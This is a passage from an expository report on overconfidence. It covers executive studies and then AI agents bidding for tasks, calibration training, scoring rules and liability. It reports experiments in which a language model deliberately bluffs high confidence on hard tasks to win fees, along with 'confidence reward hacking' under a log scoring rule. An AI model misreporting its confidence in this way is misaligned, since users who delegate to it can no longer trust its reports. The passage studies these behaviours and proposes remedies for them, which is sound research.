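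The extra patents appeared only in innovative industries. Overconfident executives were also better at turning growth opportunities into firm value, especially in those industries. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse executive turns down risky research that shareholders would want, and that overconfidence offsets this caution. In an acquisition, by contrast, an executive takes over a business he may not know how to run, and he may overrate his ability to control it.

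Innovative firms might hire confident executives, in which case confidence would not have caused the patents. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that the result survived when they left out executives who had been at their firms only a short time. That makes recent hiring an unlikely explanation, but a firm may have chosen a long-serving executive for his confidence years earlier.

### Other reasons for holding options

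All these conclusions depend on treating late option exercise as a sign of overconfidence. Malmendier and Tate consider several other explanations for it, mostly by asking what else each would predict.

| Why an executive might hold his options | What else this would predict | What Malmendier and Tate found |
|---|---|---|
| He has good private information | He profits from waiting | On average, exercising one to five years earlier and buying a share index would have paid slightly better |
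| He wants to signal confidence to investors | Investors react better to his acquisitions | They reacted worse |
| He tolerates risk | He takes good risks that a cautious executive would refuse | His acquisitions lost more value, and he avoided paying with shares |
| He wants to delay taxes | No particular effect on acquisitions | He made more of them |
| He procrastinates | He makes few other trades | More than 68% of late exercisers traded in their personal portfolios in the two years before the option's last year |

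The most serious alternative explanation is private information, since an executive who knows that his firm is undervalued should also hold his options and avoid selling shares. The earlier study gives weaker grounds for dismissing this explanation. Executives who held options past the fifth year earned on average 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points a year more than they would have from an index, although Malmendier and Tate do not consider the difference reliable. But executives who had lost money by holding at least one option, and so were presumably not well informed, still invested about 24 cents more per dollar of cash flow.

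The acquisition study uses a similar split. Only the executives who would usually have done better by exercising their options made significantly more acquisitions than their peers. But the difference between them and the executives who profited from waiting could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Kolasinski and Li (2011), in *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, prefer to measure overconfidence by an action, because an executive who does not exercise his stock options may just be procrastinating. They count an executive as overconfident if, within the next two years, he buys his own company's shares and on average earns less on them over 180 days than he would have earned on shares of similar-sized companies. American law makes executives hand over profits from trades they reverse within six months, so 180 days is about the shortest holding period that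 lets them keep a profit.

This can also mislead, because an executive with accurate beliefs will sometimes lose money too. A bad acquisition might also lower the value of the shares he buys afterwards and so make him look overconfident. Kolasinski and Li reduce this second problem by adjusting for the firm's share returns during the period when such executives usually made their purchases.

They also criticise measures based on the average paper profit on an executive's options, because these ignore whether he gained by waiting to exercise the options. One such measure was associated with better market reactions to acquisitions, when overconfidence should be associated with worse ones. Studies of regulation and pay rely heavily on such measures because researchers can calculate them for thousands of firms from a commercial database.

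Another way to measure overconfidence is by how the press describes executives. Malmendier and Tate counted newspaper and magazine articles that called an executive "confident" or "optimistic", and compared that count with the number that used words such as "cautious", "reliable" or "frugal". Executives whom journalists called confident were more likely to hold their options late, and the main acquisition results also held with the press measure. Journalists may call an executive confident because his firm is doing well, but the "confident" articles were no more likely to be about acquisitions than the "cautious" ones.

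Surveys can test beliefs more directly. *Managerial Overconfidence and Corporate Policies*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, uses the ranges in executives' forecasts to test for overprecision, which option holding can't reveal. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014), cites the same three researchers' finding that managers often misjudge how risk relates to return. It also cites a study by Graham and colleagues that found chief executives more optimistic and less risk-averse than the general population. Some executives who exercise options late may therefore know the odds but mind the risk less.

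### Do boards stop bad acquisitions or just acquisitions?

An independent board might restrain an overconfident executive because its members did not come up with the executive's projects and have less reason to believe in them. Kolasinski and Li tested this with 15,219 firm-years between 1996 and 2006. They call a board strong and independent if it has four to twelve members and outsiders hold a majority.

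Overconfidence multiplied a chief executive's odds of making an acquisition by 1.11 under strong and independent boards and by 1.5 under other boards. If an ordinary executive had a 20% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, an overconfident one would have a chance of about 22% with a strong and independent board and 27% without one. For acquisitions outside the firm's industry, the multiples were 1.49 and 2.24. The difference between boards is statistically significant for acquisitions outside the industry, but just misses the usual threshold for all acquisitions (p = 0.051).

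The boards were selective about whom they restrained. Kolasinski and Li call executives who made money buying their own company's shares justifiably confident. Strong boards had no detectable effect on how many acquisitions these executives made.

However, Kolasinski and Li found no evidence that strong boards improved the market's reaction to the deals that overconfident executives still completed. The boards apparently reduced the number of deals without improving the average deal. GPT's bug-finding reviews in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues had a similar limitation, since they lowered confidence in both good and bad patches. Reducing the number of deals can still save shareholders money because the typical acquisition by an overconfident executive loses value, but it would do harm if the typical project were good.

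Firms with a more complex business or a more powerful executive tend to have different boards, and these differences between firms may also affect acquisitions. Kolasinski and Li controlled for a range of such characteristics, including the firm's age and debt and the executive's tenure and voting power, and the estimated effect of the board hardly changed. This makes it less likely that something else explains the result, but because firms choose their own boards, the study can't rule it out as an experiment could.

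### A law that changed the boards

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It required companies to disclose more and to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, and it required executives to certify the accounts personally. The stock exchanges changed their listing rules at about the same time. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (2015), the published version of the study by Banerjee and colleagues, treats the law and the listing rules as a single change that made boards more independent.

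Banerjee and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how much overconfident executives changed their behaviour after 2002 with how much other executives did, so that anything affecting both equally drops out. Their basic equation is

investment = β₁ · After + β₂ · Confidence + β₃ · (After × Confidence) + other factors,

where "After" is 1 from 2002 onwards and 0 before. Confidence is the average paper profit on an executive's exercisable options divided by the share price, so options with an exercise price of $60 score 0.4 when the share trades at $100. The coefficient β₂ measures how much more confident executives invested before the law, and β₃ measures how that changed.

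In about 22,000 firm-years from 1992 to 2012, β₂ was 1.88 and β₃ was −1.40, so about three quarters of the extra investment disappeared. The reduction was a little under two thirds when Banerjee and colleagues compared each firm only with itself over time.

A fall in investment could mean that boards stopped wasteful projects or that they made executives timid. Banerjee and colleagues found some support for both. Risk fell in general, since these firms' shares became less sensitive to the market and moved less for firm-specific reasons. But the firms' market value and operating profits also improved relative to those of other firms. Before 2002, research and capital spending by more confident executives was associated with lower firm value, but after 2002 it no longer was. This suggests that at least some of the projects the executives dropped were bad.

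The results for acquisitions are mixed. The market's immediate reaction to deals by overconfident executives did not improve significantly, but long-run share returns and operating performance did. Higher reported profits are not conclusive either, because an executive can temporarily raise them through accounting choices.

The timing is also a problem, because share prices had fallen sharply in the two years before the law. An executive whose firm had soared in the 1990s would have had large paper profits on his options, so he would count as confident even if his beliefs were accurate. His firm might have cut investment after the crash even if its board had not changed.

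To test whether the crash explained the results, Banerjee and colleagues looked at firms that already met the requirements before 2002. If it did, executives at these firms should have cut back as well. The researchers mostly found no significant change at these firms or among the least confident executives. However, they had the necessary data for only about 7,500 firm-years, and a smaller sample is more likely to miss a real effect. Firm-specific risk did fall significantly at the firms that already complied, so the new rules may not explain the whole reduction in risk.

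Overconfident executives also seem to learn from losses and lawsuits. Kolasinski and Li found that after executives lost money on their own share purchases, they became less likely than the average executive to buy companies outside their industry. In *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that shareholders sue overconfident executives more often, that this risk fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that the executives appear to moderate their behaviour after a lawsuit.

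### Why firms pay overconfident executives in options

Boards also set executives' pay, but they don't seem to use it to restrain overconfidence. In *Executive overconfidence and compensation structure*, Humphery-Jenner, Lisic and colleagues (2016) found that overconfident executives, both chief executives and those below them, receive more of their pay in options. They conclude that firms exploit the executives' optimism by paying them in something they overvalue, as the model by Gervais and colleagues predicts. The pattern was stronger for chief executives with more bargaining power. This also fits the model, in which firms competing for an extremely overconfident manager offer him larger bonuses.

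*Overconfidence and Incentive Compensation* (2014), an earlier draft of the study, reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that bargaining power weakened the pattern, and argued that firms use options to get overconfident executives to take on worthwhile projects that others would need too much pay to attempt. In both versions, overconfident executives receive more options, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about any explanation of why.

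The study used two rule changes to help separate cause from coincidence. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, firms generally shifted pay away from options, but less so for overconfident executives. A later accounting standard made firms report the fair value of options as an expense. According to the draft, option pay then fell most for overconfident executives, and the value of their firms fell too. If the options had served only to exploit these executives, a modest cut should have done little harm to firm value.

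Option pay is especially hard to study with an option-based measure of confidence. A fast-growing firm may pay mostly in options because it is short of cash, and its rising share price will then make its executive look overconfident. The researchers reduced this concern by checking their results with other measures and with matched groups of similar executives.

Their draft also mentions a study by Otto, who found that optimistic chief executives receive smaller option grants and less pay overall. This need not contradict the other finding. If a firm cuts an executive's salary from $1 million to $400,000 and his options from $1 million to $600,000, he gets fewer options, but their share of his pay rises from 50% to 60%. Shareholders can't learn from either result whether option pay leads to better projects.

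### What carries over to AI agents

Several of these findings depend on things an AI agent doesn't have. It has no personal wealth tied up in the firm, so nobody can infer its beliefs from its portfolio or exploit them with stock options. It also doesn't avoid outside finance out of a belief that investors undervalue the firm. If overconfidence helps innovation by offsetting an executive's caution, the benefit may be small for recent AI models, because many of them showed almost no risk aversion in the lottery experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues. An executive may remember a lost investment or a lawsuit for years, but an AI agent that starts each task afresh will repeat the mistake unless someone retrains it or gives it a record of what happened.

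Executives and AI agents also differ in how they are selected. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) presents a model in which a value-maximising board is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than an accurate one. Boards may therefore have chosen the executives in these studies because their confidence suited the firm, and the same trait might do more harm in people chosen at random. Firms choose AI agents too, but they can test the same agent in many different jobs.

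The argument for independent review applies best to AI agents, because it depends only on the agent's beliefs. An agent that expects a bad project to succeed will pursue it even if its goals match the principal's. Someone who assesses the project independently has to be able to reject it, whether the agent is an executive or a program.

The contrast between inventions and acquisitions fits the gate policy described earlier, which lets an AI agent experiment freely in a private copy of the code but requires approval for steps that are hard to reverse. It also suggests extra caution in areas where the agent has no track record. Both points are inferences, since patents and acquisitions differ in many other ways.

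None of these studies can show whether an agent's confidence separates good projects from bad ones. The option measures classify an executive as overconfident or not, but don't record how sure he was of each project. They therefore can't distinguish an executive who overrates everything equally from one who can still rank his projects. For AI agents, the experiments that collect a probability estimate before each task are much better evidence on this point.

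The studies of boards suggest that a firm should measure whether the projects rejected at an approval gate were worse than the rest, as well as how many were rejected. Economists have to estimate this from share prices and accounts, because they can't run the same company twice. A firm with an AI agent can have the agent prepare 100 changes, record which ones the reviewer rejects, and then test all 100 in a private copy of the system.

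## What happens when agents win work by reporting high confidence?

A principal that gives a job to the most confident of several agents tends to select the one that overrates itself most, even if none of them is trying to mislead anyone.

Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of completing a repair, and they estimate their chances at 55%, 60%, 65%, 75% and 90%. A firm that picks the agent with the highest estimate gets the one that overrates itself most. The firm expects a 90% chance of success and gets 60%, the same as if it had picked at random.

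The winning estimate tends to be too high even when no agent has a lasting bias. If five agents are right on average but their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will be about 12 points too high on average. With ten agents, it will be about 15 points too high. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. Competition still helps if the agents' abilities differ much more than their errors do, because the highest estimate then usually comes from a better agent.

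### Promoting the risk-taker

Companies face a similar problem when they promote managers. In *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, Goel and Thakor model promotion as a tournament in which the board judges managers' ability by their results. Overconfident managers take more risk, so they have more very good results and more very bad ones. The very bad results matter less because only the manager with the best result is promoted.

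An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Ten equally able managers compete for one post, which goes to whoever earns the most. Nine choose safe projects that earn $10 million each, and the tenth chooses a project that is equally likely to earn $20 million or nothing. All ten projects have the same average return, but the tenth manager has a 50% chance of promotion and the others have less than 6% each.

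In Goel and Thakor's model, promoting an overconfident manager can benefit shareholders, because moderate overconfidence offsets a chief executive's caution. Too much overconfidence lowers the firm's value, and overconfident executives also spend too little on gathering information. The board therefore fires chief executives who are far too confident as well as those who are far too timid.

*Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that firms with busy or entrenched boards were more likely to appoint overconfident executives as CEO. This suggests that such boards may mistake lucky results from risk-taking for skill.

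### AI agents in an auction

An AI agent that bids for a task can win it on reported confidence alone, whereas managers have to produce results before they win a promotion.

In April 2026, Fradkin and Krishnan tested how six models would fare in such auctions, using 93 repairs to open-source Python software. Before each repair, a model estimated its chance of success and the amount of text it would process, which determines its computing cost. The researchers then calculated a bid from these estimates. An agent receives payment only if it succeeds, pays a $2 penalty if it fails, and pays for computing either way. If it believes its chance of success is p, the lowest payment at which it expects to break even is

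b = [computing cost + 2(1 − p)] / p.

Each auction had only one bidder and a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. The model won the task if it bid below the limit, and it was paid the full limit if it then succeeded. Ignoring computing costs, a model that estimates a 93% chance of success bids 15 cents and wins 85% of the time. One that estimates 80% bids 50 cents and wins half the time. A model that estimates less than 67% bids more than $1 and never wins.

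| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Auctions won | Realised profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 |

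The models' success rates differed by about 5 percentage points, but their average predictions differed by more than 31, so the differences in confidence mostly reflected differences in bias. Gemini and GPT-5.2 succeeded equally often, yet Gemini won almost 16 times as many auctions.

Gemini was overconfident but still earned the largest profit, partly because the other five models underrated themselves. A model that succeeds 80.6% of the time should bid about 50 cents, which would earn it about 10 cents per task on average. GPT-5.2 missed nearly all of this profit because it rarely won. Gemini won many tasks at prices too low to cover its failures, but it also won all the profitable ones. When agents can do most of the tasks on offer, they can lose more money by underrating themselves than by overrating themselves.

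Still, Gemini's reported profit of 30 cents is surprisingly high. When it won, the limit averaged about 58 cents, so at its overall success rate it should have earned about 5 cents per task after penalties. To earn 30 cents, it could have failed only about 8% of the tasks it won. It failed 19% of all 93 tasks, and its forecasts were too inaccurate to account for such a difference. Its win rate is therefore more reliable evidence than its top profit ranking.

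Auctions with one bidder also can't show whether an overconfident agent takes work from better ones. Fradkin and Krishnan therefore had all six models compete for the same 50 repairs, with a second model taking over if the first failed. The agents completed 29 repairs in one run of this market and 23 in another with nominally the same set-up. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, whose aggressive bids won it more tasks than its performance justified. When a language model assigned the tasks instead, the agents completed 27. Because the two market runs differed by six repairs, these results can't show which method is better.

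The researchers also gave each model a short summary of its own history. The summary listed the model's success rate on the other tasks, its average stated confidence, the gap between the two, and how badly it usually underestimated the amount of text it would use. Where there was enough data, the summary also included the model's results on earlier tasks from the same software project.

The average prediction across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%, and the calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But the forecasts were still slightly worse than predicting the average success rate for every task, and the average profit hardly changed (from 8.5 to 8.2 cents). The history helped the models estimate how often they succeed, but they still could not predict well enough which tasks they would complete.

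### Correcting each bidder separately

Recalibrating competing agents separately can change which one wins the work, even though it does not change how each agent ranks its own tasks. Suppose agent A states 95% confidence on tasks it completes 70% of the time, while agent B states 85% on tasks it completes 80% of the time. A firm that compares the stated numbers chooses A, but it would choose B if it first corrected them with each agent's recalibration table.

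*Agora* tests this idea. It breaks a request into steps and auctions each step to the agent with the highest score,

score = p^γ − β × cost.

Here p is the agent's corrected confidence, and cost combines price and speed on a scale from 0 to 1. A γ below 1 makes the difference between 95% and 99% matter less than the difference between 50% and 60%. The weight β sets how much cost counts. It was almost zero in the main tests, so confidence determined the winner of nearly every auction.

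| Test | Best single model | Auction with stated confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Questions across many academic subjects | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Scientific programming | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Questions about scientific papers and figures | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| Mathematics with pictures | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

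The auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five tests when it used uncorrected confidence, but better on all five when it used corrected confidence. The improvement was largest on the questions about scientific papers, where one model was better at finding the relevant figure and the other was better at reasoning about it.

Some of the other gains are less certain. The mathematics competition has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On the academic questions, 1.2 points of the gain came from updating the corrections with the right answers during the test, which a firm can do only if it quickly learns whether the work was good. The correction hardly helped with scientific programming, probably because it was derived from competitive programming problems.

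### When inflating confidence pays

These agents may all have believed their estimates, but an agent that earns more by winning work also has a reason to overstate its confidence.

*The Confidence Game* (October 2026) models how agents win work by reporting high confidence. A user can do a task herself and be certain to succeed, but the effort reduces her payoff by e. She can instead pay an agent a smaller fee, c, but the agent may fail. If success is worth r to her, she gains from delegating only when the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (e − c)/r. This delegation threshold is 70% when r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1.

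The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports either high or low confidence. It receives the fee whenever the user chooses it, even if it fails. The user doesn't know how capable the agent is or whether it reports honestly, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates to it. The game lasts two rounds, so the agent's behaviour in the first can affect whether it gets work in the second.

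Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game, meaning it cannot last once both sides respond sensibly to each other. If the user believes the agent always reports honestly, she will blame bad luck when it reports high confidence and then fails. The agent therefore has an incentive to bluff on hard tasks, because it can earn a fee without damaging its reputation.

A more suspicious user might stop delegating after a failure. If hard tasks succeed 15% of the time, bluffing on one earns the agent today's fee but carries an 85% chance of losing the next fee. The agent will bluff on every hard task if it values today's fee more than 85% of the next one. A more patient agent will bluff only some of the time. But if an agent's reputation is so good that the user would keep delegating after a failure, it will always bluff, so trusting an agent more can make its reports less honest.

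An agent may also understate its confidence, because a user who rejects it will not see it fail. In the model, this can happen only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest, so overstating confidence is the more general concern.

### A model that knew its true chances

The same study put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true chance of success on each task, so any false report was a response to incentives, not a mistake about its own ability. The researchers tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience.

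The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, even though it knew it would probably fail the hard ones. Honest reports would have separated easy tasks from hard ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The model's reports had an AUROC of about 0.71.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In cases where an agent should always bluff, it did so about 72% of the time. Its own payoff estimates help explain this. It estimated a 68% chance on average that the user would accept a high report, even where she was certain to accept it, and it underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. When its estimates favoured one report over the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. A model that predicted the user's responses better might therefore bluff more.

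The researchers also gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had it judge its own chances of answering correctly. Outside the game, its stated confidence averaged 82%, and it got 73% of the answers right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points.

The model's confidence also became less informative. Outside the game, it was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but inside the game the difference was 13.9 points. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. A firm that builds a recalibration table from ordinary tests and then uses it in a contest for work will therefore trust high reports too much.

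To estimate the loss to users, the researchers applied the model's measured behaviour to a simulated user. The potential gain from delegation is how much better off a user is with an honest agent than with no agent. A user who believed every report lost 68% of this gain. About 20 percentage points of that loss came from trusting the reports too much, which a user who understood the agent's behaviour could avoid. Every user lost the other 48 points because the reports no longer contained the necessary information.

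If all agents were strategic, the trusting user would be better off without them unless at least 64% were highly able. This threshold depends on the assumed costs and on a user who follows an exact mathematical rule. The experiment told the model that it would earn a fee for being chosen, so it shows how a model can respond to that incentive, but not how often commercial agents face it.

### Scoring rules that reward honest estimates

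A principal can counter inflated confidence by rewarding accurate forecasts. A scoring rule gives the agent points based on its stated probability and the outcome. The rule is "proper" if the agent can't expect more points by stating a probability other than the one it believes, and "strictly proper" if it would always expect fewer.

One example uses the Brier score. An agent that states a probability r gets 1 − (r − y)² points, where y is the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose the agent believes its chance of success is 60%. If it states 60%, it expects

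1 − [0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)²] = 0.76 points.

If an agent with a 60% chance of success states 90%, its expected score is 0.67 points, which is 0.09 lower than if it states 60%. The loss is the square of the exaggeration, (0.9 − 0.6)², so a small exaggeration lowers the expected score very little and a large one lowers it much more.

A simpler rule that gives r points for a success and 1 − r for a failure, where r is the agent's stated confidence, would encourage overconfidence. An agent that believes its chance of success is 60% expects 0.52 points if it states 60% and 0.60 if it states 100%.

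Like a penalty, a proper rule does not correct sincere errors by itself. The agent still has to learn from its results.

### When the forecast decides who gets the work

Proper scoring stops working if the agent also benefits from being chosen. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) calculate how much the agent will exaggerate. Their example uses the Brier score and a principal who wants to approve tasks with at least a 40% chance of success. Approval is worth 0.09 points to the agent, so it will exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points to get it.

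| True chance, known to the agent | Report if approval requires 40% | Report if approval requires 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5%, refused | 5%, refused |
| 20% | 40%, approved | 20%, refused |
| 50% | 50%, approved | 70%, approved |
| 65% | 65%, approved | 70%, approved |
| 80% | 80%, approved | 80%, approved |

If the principal requires a reported chance of 40%, agents with a true chance as low as 10% will get approval. If she requires 70%, only agents with a true chance of at least 40% find it worthwhile to claim that much, so she approves exactly the right tasks. The reports are still false, and she can't tell a 50% chance from a 65% one, but this does no harm if she only needs a yes-or-no decision.

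This solution fails if approval is worth too much. With the firm's delegation threshold of 60%, an agent at the threshold can exaggerate only up to 100%, which loses it 0.16 points. If approval is worth more than that, even agents below the threshold will claim 100%. With a threshold of 90%, approval must be worth no more than 0.01 points for the solution to work. The method is therefore weakest for tasks where failure does the most harm, unless the score counts for far more than being chosen.

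The principal must also know what approval is worth to the agent, and the agent's estimate of its own chance of success must be accurate. An agent that estimates its chance at 50% when it is really 30% will claim 70% and obtain approval.

Scoring can also reward dishonest reports if the firm can score only the tasks that the agent attempts. Suppose the firm chooses an agent only if it reports at least a 60% chance of success. A chosen agent earns 1 − (r − y)² points, where r is the reported chance and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a refused agent earns nothing. An agent with a 20% chance can claim 60% and expect 0.68 points, so it will inflate its report. If the firm removes the 1 and deducts (r − y)², every attempt loses points on average unless the outcome is certain. Even an agent with an 80% chance would then prefer to understate it and be refused. Adding 1 would not affect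 honesty if the firm scored every forecast, but here it changes whether the agent wants to be chosen.

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) proposes paying the agent an amount that offsets its interest in the decision. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster who is related to a banquet hall's owner whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in the hall. If the mayor knows how much the forecaster gains from a booking, she can subtract that amount from the forecaster's pay whenever she books the hall. The forecaster then has no reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

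In the example from Lovén and Tarkoma, the principal would deduct 0.09 points for each approval. This makes the agent's reports honest, although she approves the same tasks as she would by requiring 70% confidence. The deduction has to be fairly exact, because if it is 0.01 points too small, the agent can still gain by overstating its confidence by up to 10 percentage points.

### What calibration training has achieved

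Developers can use scoring rules as training rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = y − (r − y)²,

where y is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports it honestly, the expected reward is p². The model therefore still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

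Some other proper rules lack this property. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln r for a right answer and −ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. A model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected total reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can arise on practical datasets.

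Researchers used the Brier reward to train a small model to answer questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% versus 63.0%). On unfamiliar sets of questions, its calibration error rose to 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training.

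*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies the same idea to agents that work in many steps. Training a small model on recorded runs raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 on text games, and from 0.46 to 0.85 on simulated shopping.

These figures partly reflect how long a run had lasted, since long runs tend to fail. On the household tasks and text games, a forecast based only on step number and output length did better than the trained confidence. After the researchers controlled for both, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81.

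They also trained an agent as it performed household tasks. Its AUROC in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 when they rewarded only the correct format. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

Both studies used small models, and neither assigned work based on the model's confidence. They show that training can reduce sincere errors. In the first experiment in *The Confidence Game*, the researchers told the model the true probabilities, so it had no such errors, but it still bluffed.

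### Records, audits and neutral pay

A principal who has to choose among agents has three remedies. She can keep a track record for each agent, audit some tasks at random, or make an agent's reward independent of whether she chooses it.

| Remedy | Effect on sincere overestimation | Effect on deliberate inflation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record for each agent | Corrects it | Discounts it while the agent's behaviour stays the same | Covers only tasks the agent attempted |
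| Random audits | Reveal it | Reveal it, and deter it if the agent could lose work | Cost money and may risk failures |
| Reward independent of selection | None | Removes the reason for it | The principal must know what selection is worth |

Track records are best at detecting large exaggerations. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number of results needed to detect an exaggeration rises with the inverse square of its size. By the formula used earlier for recalibration records, with a 5% chance of error, detecting an exaggeration of 30 points takes about 17 results, and detecting one of 10 points takes about 150. An agent that exaggerates slightly can therefore win work for a long time before its record shows the exaggeration.

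The record should come from tests, because completion claims are unreliable and customers' judgements may be too. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which 25 AI agents hired one another. Buyers chose contractors by price, written proposal and payment history. They had to pay at least half the agreed price, and decided whether to pay the rest after inspecting the work, without seeing its true score. Liu and colleagues found persistent friction over payment. In such a market, a good contractor may have a poor payment history because it worked for a stingy buyer.

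A firm can also audit tasks it refused to give the agent. If it had the agent attempt 5% of them as a test and multiplied the score on each by 20, every forecast would count equally on average, so the agent could no longer avoid its score by being refused. The agent would still have an incentive to be chosen, though, and such large, infrequent scores would slow its learning.

The firm can also include tasks that it knows the agent will almost certainly fail. An agent that bluffs on 56% of such tasks has a 98% chance of bluffing on at least one of five. An agent that sincerely overrates itself would also report high confidence on these tasks, so the firm should ask about some tasks twice in separate conversations, once when the answer decides who gets the work and once when it doesn't. Any consistent difference shows how much the incentive inflates the answers.

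An agent whose reward doesn't depend on being selected has no incentive to exaggerate its confidence, but it can still overrate itself by mistake. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, separate agents estimated whether a repair would succeed, and they were still overconfident. An AI agent's developer controls its training rewards and can avoid rewarding it for winning work. A firm that buys the agent usually can't inspect those rewards, and a supplier that charges for each attempt benefits when the agent reports high confidence.

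Track records and neutral rewards therefore work best together. The firm can tell agents that their forecasts will not affect who gets the work only if that is true, for example when it collects forecasts to build a recalibration table for each agent. When it uses forecasts to assign work, it should build the tables from forecasts given under the same assignment rule, and rebuild them if the rule changes.

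## Who should pay when an overconfident agent fails?

Some AI agents will fail however well a firm chooses and checks them, and they may harm people who never agreed to rely on them. Who pays then usually depends on one of three legal rules. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, even if they were careful. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Under vicarious liability, one party pays for another's wrong, as an employer does when its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist.

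Liability rules compensate victims and also give people who expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them. An optimist expects fewer accidents and so has less reason to take care.

### Care when the risk looks too small

Suppose an agent's mistake would cause harm of 100 to outsiders, and the chance of a mistake is 10%. An outside test costs the firm 4 and cuts the chance to 5%. The test prevents an expected harm of 5, so it is worth running. A court that knew the true risks would find the firm negligent for skipping it. This example and its numbers are invented. The table shows what the firm expects to pay in total.

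| Share of the true risk the firm perceives | Strict liability, without and with the test | Negligence, without and with the test |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 and 9 (runs the test) | 10 and 4 (runs the test) |
| Half | 5 and 6.5 (skips it) | 5 and 4 (runs the test) |
| One third | 3.3 and 5.7 (skips it) | 3.3 and 4 (skips it) |

Under strict liability, the test only halves what the firm expects to pay in damages. A firm that perceives half the true risk thinks this saves 2.5, which is less than the test's cost of 4. Under negligence, a firm that runs the test owes nothing if harm still occurs, so the same firm believes it can avoid a liability of 5 by spending 4. In this example, a firm must perceive at least 80% of the true risk to run the test under strict liability, but only 40% under negligence.

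Only the firm's beliefs matter here, but a firm that trusts its agent adopts the agent's errors. The agent in the earlier table fails at 20% of the tasks to which it gives a 95% chance of success. A firm that believed the agent would put the risk at 5%, a quarter of the true rate, and would skip the test under either rule. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the failure rate implied by ordinary reviews of finished patches was about 42% of the true rate for GPT-5.2-Codex, 29% for Gemini 3 Pro and 53% for Claude Opus 4.5. With the costs above, a negligence rule would barely persuade a firm that believed GPT's reviews to test, and would fail to persuade one that believed Gemini's.

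Eric Posner reached a similar ranking in *Probability Errors* (2004), where negligence works better than strict liability when injurers are moderately optimistic. But the ranking depends on what the firm gets wrong. If it believed the test cut the risk from 6% to 1%, it would still expect the test to prevent a harm of 5 and would run it under both rules. If it believed the risk was 10% with or without the test, it would skip the test under strict liability but run it under negligence, just to avoid being at fault.

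Franzoni (2022), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, draws this distinction between beliefs about risk and beliefs about precautions. When the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, Franzoni recommends the opposite rule, strict liability with damages greater than the harm. If the victim expects harm 10% of the time and the injurer 5% of the time, another dollar of damages is worth 10 cents to the victim and seems to cost the injurer only 5 cents, so both would agree to higher damages in advance. Higher damages can also restore the injurer's incentive to take care. In the example above, the firm that perceives half the risk would run the test under strict liability if damages were at least 160.

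Franzoni assumes that both beliefs are reasonable because the evidence is inconclusive. That may be true for a new agent without a record, but not when a firm's records show that its agent fails four times as often as it predicts. In that case, part of the apparent gain from higher damages comes from a mistake, as with the gains from paying overconfident managers in bonuses.

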